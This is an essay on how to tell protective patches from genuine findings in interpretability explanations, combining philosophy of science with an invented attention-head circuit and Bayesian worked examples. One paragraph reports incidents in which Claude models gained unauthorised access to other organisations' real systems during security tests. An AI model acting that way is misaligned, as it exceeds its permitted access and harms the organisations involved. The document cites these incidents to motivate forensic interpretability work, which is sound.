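# Telling protective patches from genuine findings in interpretability explanations

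## What an interpretability explanation is and how it meets an anomaly

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining what happens inside it. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many simple steps, and training on data determines the details of those steps. Because no programmer writes down how a language model picks the next word, researchers have to work it out afterwards, much as a biologist works out what an organ does. Their explanations are hypotheses that may be wrong.

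Sooner or later, an experiment produces an anomaly, which is a result that contradicts an explanation as first stated. The researcher can then drop the explanation or change it to fit the result. Sometimes the change is a genuine finding, meaning that the altered explanation also makes a new prediction that testing confirms. A protective patch accounts for the anomaly but yields no new prediction that survives a test, so it preserves a favoured explanation without adding to what anyone knows about the network. When someone first proposes a change, it can be impossible to tell whether it is a finding or a patch.

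### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

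Inside a layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For example, while the model processes the last word of a sentence, a head can bring in information about a name near the beginning. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and produces one number, which is large when the input fits the pattern the neuron responds to.

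A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this computation as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where x is the input, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation in layer l, and the activations of the last layer are the output. Researchers with access to the model can read every activation exactly, but it is hard to say what the activations mean.

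A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for instance that a text is in French. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers also look for features in directions, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. A popular tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE as re-expressing a list of N activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers then treat the longer list as a dictionary of the network's concepts. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few latents, so it remains an open question whether the dictionary is the only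 possible one, or the one the network uses.

A circuit is a small set of components that, according to some explanation, carries out a given behaviour. To test a claim about a circuit, researchers interfere with the network. In ablation they remove a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zero or with an average over many inputs. In activation patching they replace an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another and see what changes in the output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If copying in one head's activation from "The capital of France is" turns the answer into "Paris", that head was carrying information about the country. (Activation patching has nothing to do with protective patches. The first is a laboratory technique and the second is a repair to an explanation.)

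These experiments support less than people often claim. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a researcher can tell from a layer's activations whether a model is about to refuse a request, then refusal is readable at that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. Ablating a circuit gives similarly limited evidence, because it shows only the effect of one chosen ablation on one set of prompts.

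### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps. Researchers first break the network into parts, such as heads, neurons or SAE latents. They then describe what the parts do and how they interact. Finally, they validate the description by testing its predictions. If the predictions fail, they have to change either the decomposition or the description.

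A researcher whose claim about a neuron fails validation can respond in several ways. She can say that the neuron was the wrong part to look at and that the real unit is a direction across fifty neurons. She can keep the neuron but describe its job differently. Or she can keep the whole explanation and say that the validation was faulty. Each of these replies is sometimes correct.

The choice also depends on taste and purpose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists falsifiability as one feature of the explanations this field looks for, but adds that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and what she wants to do with the result. Someone who needs a crude way to steer a model can use a coarser explanation than someone who wants guarantees about its performance. So after a failed test, it is easy, and often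 reasonable, to say that the description was too coarse.

### Why a failed prediction does not name the culprit

Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis on its own predicts nothing. To get from it to an observable result, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else interferes. Write H for the core claim, the part of the explanation that its defenders want to keep, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions, and P for the prediction. The test then has this form:

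(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies P.

If P turns out false, at least one item inside the brackets is false. Nothing more follows.

Duhem illustrated the point in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a test of the theory that light consists of particles. The theory, as Newton and his successors developed it, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Many people concluded that the particle hypothesis was false. Duhem objected that the experiment showed only that at least one of the propositions behind the prediction was false, and that physicists who cared enough could have kept the particle hypothesis and changed another proposition. In his words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Quine later extended the problem to all knowledge and held that a person can keep any belief by making large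 enough changes to other beliefs.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption for an anomaly can be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's mechanics. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match predictions, astronomers tried the same approach and postulated a planet near the Sun called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. The reasoning behind the two proposals was nearly identical, and only looking for the planets showed which proposal was right.

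Duhem thought that the problem belonged to physics and that testing was logically simpler in physiology. His example from physiology is effectively an ablation. An experimenter who believes that a certain nerve root carries the signals for movement cuts it and watches whether part of the body stops moving. Duhem, following the physiologist Claude Bernard, says that the experimenter must report any movement that remains and may not attribute it to a secondary cause "unless some special experiment has given evidence of this cause". Later philosophers have mostly rejected the idea that physiology escapes the problem, but the rule about remaining movement applies almost unchanged to neural networks.

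Duhem also compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a living patient as a whole, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. Interpretability researchers can remove any part of a network, as a watchmaker can, but they still have the doctor's problem because the rest of the network may behave differently once a part is gone. Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science*, a page on a website about standards of evidence for interpretability, applies Duhem's point to ablation: when removing a component has little effect, the component may not belong to the circuit, or the ablation method may be unsuitable.

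### A small invented circuit

Suppose a language model is given "Dr Okafor came in. The nurse said hello to Dr" and continues with "Okafor". A researcher notices two attention heads, A and B, that attend from the last word to the earlier name. She explains the behavior as a two-head circuit in which A and B copy the name to the output. She tests this on 200 sentences of the same form, each with a different name, and the intact model gets 190 right. If her explanation is correct, ablating both heads should make the score collapse, but the model still gets 180 right after she ablates them.

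The core claim is that A and B do the copying. The prediction also depended on the assumptions that the ablation removed the information about the name and that no other part of the network would supply the name once A and B were gone. The researcher could give up the core claim and conclude that A and B hardly matter. She could instead blame the ablation. That would be a serious concern if she had replaced the heads' outputs with an average and most of the test sentences had used the same name, because the average would still contain that name. It is less of a concern with 200 different names. Or she could propose a hidden substitute, another head that is nearly idle in the intact model but copies the name when A and B are missing.

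The substitute explains the result perfectly, which is a reason for suspicion. The researcher would have counted a collapse in the score as support for A and B, and by appealing to a substitute she can count the lack of a collapse as support too. So far the explanation has survived only because no result of this experiment could have counted against it.

For the proposal to become a genuine finding, it has to say something that could turn out false. The researcher might name a particular head, C, and commit herself to these results before she runs the experiments:

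- Removing A, B and C together ruins the score, while removing A, B and some other head chosen at random does not. Without the random control, a collapse might only show that the model breaks when it loses three heads.
- In the intact model C pays little attention to the earlier name, and once A and B are gone it pays much more. If C was busy copying the name all along, it is no substitute, and the original circuit was simply incomplete.
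- With A and B removed, patching in C's activation from a sentence about Dr Lindqvist makes the model answer "Lindqvist".

The researcher also needs to test her explanation on new sentences. If she chose C because removing it did more damage than removing any other head in the model, then the damage on the sentences she used in that search is no evidence for her explanation. A prediction is novel if its outcome played no part in building the explanation.

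The claim that there is a substitute is a protective patch if it never gets this far. "There must be a backup somewhere" rules out almost nothing. Naming C is better, but not if researchers switch to D when C fails, then suggest that the backup is spread thinly over many heads when D fails too. Each of these claims fits the data at the time someone makes it. Philosophers of science have worked out more exact criteria for such repairs. Researchers found a real case of substitute heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

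Even when researchers confirm that a substitute does the job without A and B, they have to narrow the original explanation. "A and B copy the name" suggested that the model needs A and B for the job, and it doesn't. The explanation now covers only what the heads do in the intact model. A researcher who confirms the substitute but keeps stating the circuit in its old form hides part of the finding.

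### The demand for explanations that can fail

The worry about unfalsifiable explanations predates most current methods. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures instead of hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their examples was a "sentiment neuron", a single neuron in a text-predicting network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated the neuron, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed, which counts against the natural explanation that the network uses this neuron to judge sentiment.

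Leavitt and Morcos did not treat that result as decisive either. Several neurons may carry the same information, so removing one may do little even if it matters. Ablation also removes a neuron only after the network has been trained with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a neuron in the first place. In earlier work, they had avoided this problem by penalising networks during training for developing neurons that respond selectively to particular classes of input. The networks largely did without such neurons and in some cases performed better. This is a good example of using a different experiment to answer a doubt about an auxiliary assumption.

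They also showed how to sharpen a hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some shows little about what they do. A better version is that ablating them should lower accuracy. The strongest version is that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that if the network relies on directions spread across neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. A researcher who has written this down in advance has far less room to repair her hypothesis afterwards, because a result that counts against it would also support the rival.

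The complaint persisted into 2026. Lee and colleagues grant that causal and mechanistic work is more falsifiable than the heatmaps and visualisations that Leavitt and Morcos criticised, but they judge that many current interpretations still fall short. Intervening on a proposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Several different features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one of their examples, a "refusal" feature that an SAE found in chat-formatted data failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text. They ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. Theirs is a position paper, and they support the word "many" with examples rather than a count. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address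 the same gap in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, arguing that as the tools improve, attention is moving from what people can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

Interpretability explanations now have practical uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, 2026 that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had shifted from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks towards present-day safety work, including forensic investigation of real misbehaviour. Lindsey cites, among other cases, those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that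 they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Lindsey, investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An account of what it was thinking is an interpretability explanation, so it can meet anomalies and be repaired like any other. If the repair is only a protective patch, the developer may correct the wrong cause and leave the real one in the model.

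## What makes a repair to a theory ad hoc

In ordinary English, a hypothesis is ad hoc if someone made it up to deal with a particular problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the word in this sense describes the proposer's motive, not the hypothesis's content. There is nothing obviously wrong with having that motive, and a researcher who suggests a backup head because her ablation didn't hurt the model's performance is doing what researchers should do. Anyone who uses "ad hoc" as a criticism has to find some further fault in the repair, and philosophers disagree about what that fault is.

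In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes uses bread to illustrate the kind of repair that most people dislike. Somebody believes that all bread is nourishing. After a batch of French bread makes people ill, she believes that all bread except that batch is nourishing. Her new claim fits the facts, but it predicts nothing new about other loaves and doesn't explain why people fell ill.

### Independent tests

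The philosopher Karl Popper called a conjecture ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and it "cannot be tested independently". If the believer in bread had blamed a fungus in the flour, her repair would not have been ad hoc, because a chemist could look for the fungus in other loaves from the same mill. In the invented circuit with two name-copying heads, "there must be a backup somewhere" is ad hoc by Popper's definition, but "head C is the backup" is not, because it can be tested independently.

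Popper gave two reasons for distrusting ad hoc repairs. The first was that they are circular, because someone offers a theory to explain a fact and then cites that same fact as the only reason to believe the theory. The philosopher Greg Bamford replied that this isn't circular, because being evidence for a theory is a different relation from being explained by it. Popper's second reason was that science should look for theories that rule out more, and a repair with no further consequences doesn't help with that. Bamford disputed this too, but further consequences are what the repaired claim about bread is missing.

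A bigger problem is that anyone can make a repair testable by attaching an unrelated prediction to it, and many testable repairs are false. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar therefore separated three faults that a repair can have: it may have no new consequences, which was Popper's complaint; it may have new consequences that nobody has verified; or it may fit badly with the ideas behind the theory.

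Supporters of the phlogiston theory held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burn, supporters proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This repair accounted for the measurements, but it clashed with the general belief that substances don't have negative weight.

By Zahar's standard, a repair is ad hoc until it passes a test. Some philosophers count Wolfgang Pauli's proposal of the neutrino as an ad hoc rescue, but physicists later detected the particle. So the label depends on the evidence at the time, and someone who applies it to a new repair may later have to withdraw it.

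### New facts, some of them confirmed

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged repairs as a series rather than one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his unit of assessment, the research programme, as a sequence of theories that share a hard core of claims their supporters have decided not to give up. When a prediction fails, supporters instead change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, called the protective belt. In Newtonian astronomy, the laws of motion and gravitation form the hard core, and assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the planets belong to the belt. A programme also includes advice about how to change the belt. For example, when a planet strays from its calculated orbit, the Newtonian advice is to look for another body pulling on it.

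Unlike Popper, Lakatos saw nothing wrong with shielding the core. He thought every theory has unsolved anomalies from the start, so scientists who dropped a theory at the first anomaly would never keep one. He judged repairs by whether they led to anything new. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts facts that neither the earlier versions nor rival programmes would lead anyone to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out true. It must meet both conditions to count as progressive, and otherwise it is degenerating.

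One of Lakatos's examples of progress was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used part of the comet's path and Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where it would return, and decades later it did. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose bold early predictions, such as the impoverishment of the working class and revolution in the most industrial countries, failed. He complained that Marxists then explained each failure with a hypothesis "cooked up after the event". The difference between a genuine finding and a protective patch is Lakatos's distinction applied to a single repair.

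Critics objected that Lakatos's criterion has no deadline. He admitted that a degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always say that it will. This objection is fair if the criterion is supposed to tell researchers when to quit, but the criterion works better for judging a programme's record so far. An outsider can point out that the last three repairs to an explanation produced no confirmed prediction, whatever the people working on it decide to do next.

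### Neptune and Vulcan

If confirmation decides whether a repair is ad hoc, nobody can judge the repair when it is first proposed. Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan, and only Neptune turned out to exist, but the criteria above don't distinguish the two proposals at the time.

The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan both passed Popper's test, because people can look for a planet. Neither had the fault of negative-weight phlogiston, since looking for an unseen body is what a Newtonian astronomer should do. If anything, Vulcan was the better supported proposal, because the same method had already found Neptune.

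*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a psychologist's review of how people protect their beliefs, recounts that many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan and that Leverrier died convinced the planet was real. A first report of success can therefore be wrong, especially if the people making it already know what they hope to see.

Philosophers have found that some of the assumptions Adams and Leverrier used to predict Neptune's existence and location were false. The sighting therefore confirmed that the planet existed, but not everything that went into the calculation. Similarly, a researcher who correctly predicts that removing head C as well will ruin the score has good evidence that C matters, but less evidence for her account of why C takes over.

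About a year passed between the calculations for Neptune and its sighting. During that year, it was fair to call the repair unresolved and useful to ask what observation would settle it.

### Which facts count as new

Popper and Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This view oddly gives general relativity no credit for explaining the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it long before. Zahar argued that Mercury's orbit should count as novel because Einstein didn't use it to construct his theory. He and John Worrall went on to defend a version in which a fact is novel for a theory if the theorist didn't build the theory to fit it, regardless of when the fact was discovered.

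The philosopher Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions seem irrelevant to whether her theory is true. If two people wrote down the same theory, one after seeing the data and the other without seeing it, it would be strange for the data to support only one copy.

Worrall's answer was to ask whether the theorist *needed* the fact, regardless of what she did with it. He treats a theory as a core claim with free parameters, which are values the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. If a physicist shines this light through two slits and works out the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands, the pattern will fit her theory because she used it to fill in the missing value. The pattern supports the more specific theory, with the wavelength filled in, only if she has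 other evidence that light is a wave. If she then uses that wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, her success supports the wave theory itself.

Worrall makes the same point about planets that temporarily seem to move backwards in the sky. In Copernicus's theory, the Earth orbits the Sun and regularly passes other planets, so an observer on Earth should see this apparent backward motion. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could reproduce it only by adding circles and adjusting them to fit. Both systems matched the observations, but the observations supported the core of Copernicus's theory much more. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall says outright that whether the theory or the evidence came first makes no difference in itself to how much the evidence supports the theory.

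In the invented circuit, the identity of the backup head is a free parameter, so the sentences a researcher used to pick head C can't also be evidence that the model has a backup.

Evidence can support a theory that someone built to fit it, though some philosophers went so far as to claim that it never does. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of averaging a class's test scores and then claiming that the class average is that number. The claim comes straight from the data, and the data could hardly support it better. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes a case much like a repair, in which a hypothesis predicts a long run of data and a scientist then modifies it to cover one more result. If evidence used to build a hypothesis could not support it, the improved hypothesis would have no support, while the worse original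 would keep all of its support.

Mayo's own criterion is that a test supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false. The class average easily meets this criterion, but a child-rearing study she discusses does not. The investigators compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to occur by chance, so picking them out afterwards was not much of a test. A researcher who ablates every head in a model and reports the one with the most dramatic effect has the same problem.

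Mayo's criterion also explains when it is legitimate to blame the equipment. In 1919, British expeditions photographed stars during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. One set of results from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict him, and the astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right, since they had good evidence of the damage. The philosopher Robert Hudson argues that they had legitimate reasons to question whether the result was unreliable. Both assume that a claim of faulty equipment needs its own evidence. A researcher who says that her ablation was faulty needs such evidence too.

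### Why prediction is more impressive than fit

Even if the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in itself, successful predictions may impress people because they suggest that the predictor has a reliable method. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in 10²⁹, so she almost certainly has some method that works, while the first person has given no sign of having one.

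Marc Lange then changed the example so that the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. Now both people predict the hundredth toss about equally well, because anybody can see the pattern. This suggests that prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a real pattern in the data. Prediction adds little when people can check for that directly.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the advantage of prediction to protection against overfitting. Real measurements contain errors, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point, errors included, and then do badly on new points. Someone who adjusts a theory to fit data she already has, which philosophers call accommodation, may be fitting the errors, whereas someone who predicts the data in advance can't fit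 errors she hasn't seen. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the researcher does nothing to guard against overfitting.

One guard is a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log Pr(data | best version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A model scores higher the more probable it makes the data, and it loses one point for each parameter. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. A repair that adds one adjustable part to an explanation to account for one mildly surprising result may not meet that threshold.

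Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists to show when it matters who predicted what. Penny sees half the data, proposes a theory and predicts the other half. Annie sees all the data before she proposes hers. A reader who knows both theories and can calculate their scores should compare the scores and ignore the history. If she can't calculate them, Penny's success is a reason to think her theory is less overfitted than Annie's. Hitchcock and Sober don't say how often scientists can calculate the scores, which limits what anyone can conclude from their argument about science in general. In interpretability, researchers often can't, because scoring a circuit described in English requires counting its adjustable parts and there is no agreed way to do that. A confirmed prediction is therefore stronger evidence in interpretability than in a field with good scores.

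Dellsén offers another defense of accommodation. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to manipulate or invent data that confirm it. If she built her theory around existing data, nobody can suspect her of having faked them to suit the theory. He accepts that prediction has its own advantages and thinks science needs both. His argument is about fraud, but a milder version applies to honest researchers. Someone who has predicted that head C matters, and can still choose between several ablation methods, may settle on the one that makes C look important.

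### Repairs that remove a contradiction

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, thought all of this was too narrow. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he judged theories by the problems they solve, which he divided into empirical and conceptual. Empirical problems are questions about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall. Conceptual problems arise when, for example, a theory contradicts itself or conflicts with another theory that scientists accept. For Laudan, a repair that removes such a conflict is progress even if it predicts nothing new. According to a review on the University of California Press page for the book, he objected that his predecessors measured progress by "strictly empirical criteria" and that the history of science doesn't support their view. Replying to his critics in *Philosophy of Progress*, he defended the book as an attempt to describe how scientists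 actually make decisions.

He has a point, and it applies to interpretability. Suppose two groups seem to contradict each other about an attention head. One says it copies names and the other says it doesn't, but the first means what the head adds to the output and the second means where it attends. A third researcher notices the confusion and introduces separate terms for the two behaviors. She has made no prediction, but it would be silly to call her work a protective patch.

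*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) observes that Laudan's theory requires him to count and weigh problems, and it's hard to see how anyone would do this. In interpretability, for example, it's unclear how many cleared-up confusions make up for one failed ablation. Scientists also haven't always preferred the theory with fewer problems. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* describes chemists who, between 1840 and 1885, preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one.

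It seems best to credit researchers for removing a contradiction without counting that as evidence about the network. This distinction matters most when a clarification also explains away an awkward result. If the two-head explanation fails its ablation test and its author then says that by "copies the name" she only ever meant "attends to the name", the explanation has become more consistent, but it no longer makes the prediction that failed.

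### Falsifiable and hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, bring many of these ideas together for interpretability. To help researchers choose between competing explanations of a network, they list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Their framework requires falsifiability, so an explanation that yields no testable predictions isn't a valid mechanistic explanation. Among valid explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

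They call success on new data fruitfulness. They write x_T for the data a researcher used to fit the explanation E, and x_I for data she didn't have at the time. Accuracy is then P(x_T | E), the probability E assigns to the old data, and fruitfulness is P(x_I | E). They compare the two to a machine-learning model's performance on its training data and on a test set. This is close to the distinction between accommodation and prediction, in everyday machine-learning terms.

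They take the idea of being hard to vary from the physicist David Deutsch, along with an example about why there are seasons.

- "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" isn't falsifiable. A year without seasons would not count against it.
- In a Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes a deal under which her daughter Persephone visits Hades once a year. Demeter is sad while Persephone is away, and the world turns cold. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at the same time, and in fact Australia and Athens have winter at different times. But it's easy to vary. A storyteller could swap in different gods or a different quarrel and keep all the same predictions.
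- The Earth's axis tilts relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. This is falsifiable too, and every detail does some work. The tilt also implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, so nobody can drop that consequence without dropping the explanation.

The Demeter story is the most useful of the three for judging repairs because it shows that a theory can pass Popper's test and still be poor. When travellers report that Australia has its winter in July, a defender of the myth can say, without contradicting the rest of the story, that Demeter is sad only about the half of the world she is in.

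Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is accuracy on the old data and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. This has the same shape as Akaike's score, with a general measure of complexity in place of the number of parameters.

The formula doesn't fully match the idea. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that patching a good explanation should make it worse at predicting new data, but their formula contains only the old data. Suppose an explanation made some result almost impossible and the result happened anyway. A short patch that accounts for the result will greatly improve the fit while adding little complexity, so the patched version scores higher than the original. The score therefore penalizes only long patches. It also depends on how one measures complexity. They discuss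 three measures, acknowledge that these may rank explanations differently, and leave open which is right for interpretability.

Researchers who applied the idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found that SAEs satisfy it only moderately well. Some active SAE latents have little effect on what the model does next, so they are effectively free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary, or let more latents be active at once, without a clear justification.

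An appendix offers a more direct test, adapted from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Call the added hypothesis R, the original explanation E and the background theories B. R is ad hoc if it explains the awkward result but gets no support from E or B. The measure is

ad hocness = P(R) − P(R | E, B)

so a repair scores high if it looks less likely once one takes the existing explanation and background knowledge into account. Negative-weight phlogiston does badly, because everything else that chemists believed counted against it. An unknown planet pulling on Mercury does very well, since Newtonian astronomy and the discovery of Neptune both made such a planet more believable. Vulcan's good score shows what the measure can't do. It is a way of deciding which repairs deserve a test first, and a researcher who has only a good score hasn't shown that her repair is true.

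### How much blame the core claim should take

Bayesian philosophers treat confidence in a claim as a probability and use Bayes' rule to update it on new evidence. This gives them an answer to the Duhem–Quine problem, because they can calculate how strongly a failed prediction counts against each of the claims used to derive it, which logic alone can't determine.

In the two-head circuit example, let H be the core claim that the two heads copy the name, and let A be the auxiliary assumption that nothing else in the model takes over once they are ablated. Before the ablation, the researcher gives H a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.9, and treats them as independent. The model's score then hardly drops. This anomaly is impossible if H and A are both true, and she gives it a probability of 0.5 in every other case.

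| H | A | Before | Chance of anomaly | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| false | true | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.73 |
| false | false | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.185, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. H can now be true only if A is false, so the probability of H has fallen from 0.7 to about 0.19. The probability of A has fallen much less, from 0.9 to 0.73. Because the researcher was confident that nothing would take over, she should mostly blame her core claim.

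Now suppose that she had reason to expect backups, perhaps because she had found them in about half of the similar models she had studied. She would start with A at 0.5, and the same sum would leave H at about 0.54. The anomaly is the same, but most of the blame now falls on the auxiliary, and she can reasonably go on believing in her two heads. Gershman gives a general formula for this, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

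P(H | anomaly) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

This version is for independent H and A. It holds when the anomaly affects H only by ruling out the combination of H and A, which is why the 0.5 in the table drops out. Gershman concludes that a person can keep a belief after bad news without wishful thinking, and that "ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses, such as Neptune, that were improbable beforehand and fit the anomaly very well, not a special category.

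*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) shows that the starting probabilities matter less than how well rivals to the core claim explain the anomaly. Its example is the Moon, which appeared to be speeding up over the centuries. Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in his calculation. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and that only about one-fiftieth of the probability given to rival theories went to those that could explain the speeding up. On these figures, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the assumption drops to about 0.003.

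The result holds even if the auxiliary starts out more probable than the theory. With Newton's theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.067. If we applied Dorling's one-fiftieth to the two-head circuit, with H at 0.7 and A at 0.9 as in the table, H would fall to 0.66 instead of 0.19.

An interpretability researcher who keeps her core claim after a failed ablation usually can't say, as the Newtonians could about the Moon, that rival theories don't explain the result either. Dorling contrasts astronomy with the theories of Marx and Freud, whose rivals easily explained the results that conflicted with those theories, so the results counted mainly against the core claims. The obvious rival to the two-head explanation is that other heads do the copying, which would explain why the model does well without these two.

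The calculation is also easy to abuse. The difference between 0.19 and 0.54 comes entirely from how sure the researcher was of A before the anomaly, and afterwards she can easily persuade herself that she was never very sure. Dorling tries to limit this by choosing figures that fit what scientists said at the time and by checking that his conclusions hold for a range of figures. A researcher today could write down how sure she is of A before running the experiment.

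A new test can provide evidence about H that argument about starting probabilities can't. Suppose H has a probability of 0.54 after the anomaly, and some new result has a probability of 0.9 under the repaired account, with its backup head, and 0.2 under the rivals. If the result occurs, the odds on H are multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and its probability rises to 0.84. If the result doesn't occur, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.8 and the probability falls to 0.13. A researcher who started out sure that there were no backups, and so had H at 0.19, would raise it to only about 0.51 after a success.

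A repair that is compatible with every outcome can't make this gain. Someone who believes "There is a backup somewhere, in some form" has no more reason to expect the new result than someone who doesn't. Both give the result the same probability, so the factor is 1 and H stays at 0.54 whatever happens. The probabilities of the two outcomes have to add up to 1, so even if the repair's defender feels that her account would have explained either outcome equally well, she can't give 0.9 to both, and she can gain from one only by accepting a loss from the other.

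The rise to 0.84 assumes that every version of the repair predicts the new result, but usually the versions differ. Suppose five different heads are equally likely to be the backup, and each version predicts success only when the researcher tests its own head. For the other heads, it gives success the same 0.2 probability as the rivals do. If the test of head C succeeds, H rises only to about 0.66. If it fails, H falls from 0.54 to 0.49, and such a small drop makes it tempting to move on to head D. After all five tests have failed, H is at 0.13, the same as after a single failure if every version had made the same prediction. This works only if the researcher fixed the list of five beforehand, for instance by preregistering it, which means filing her predictions before she runs the experiments. If she can add a sixth head when the fifth one fails, H need not fall that far.

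## How easily the methods fit an explanation to any network

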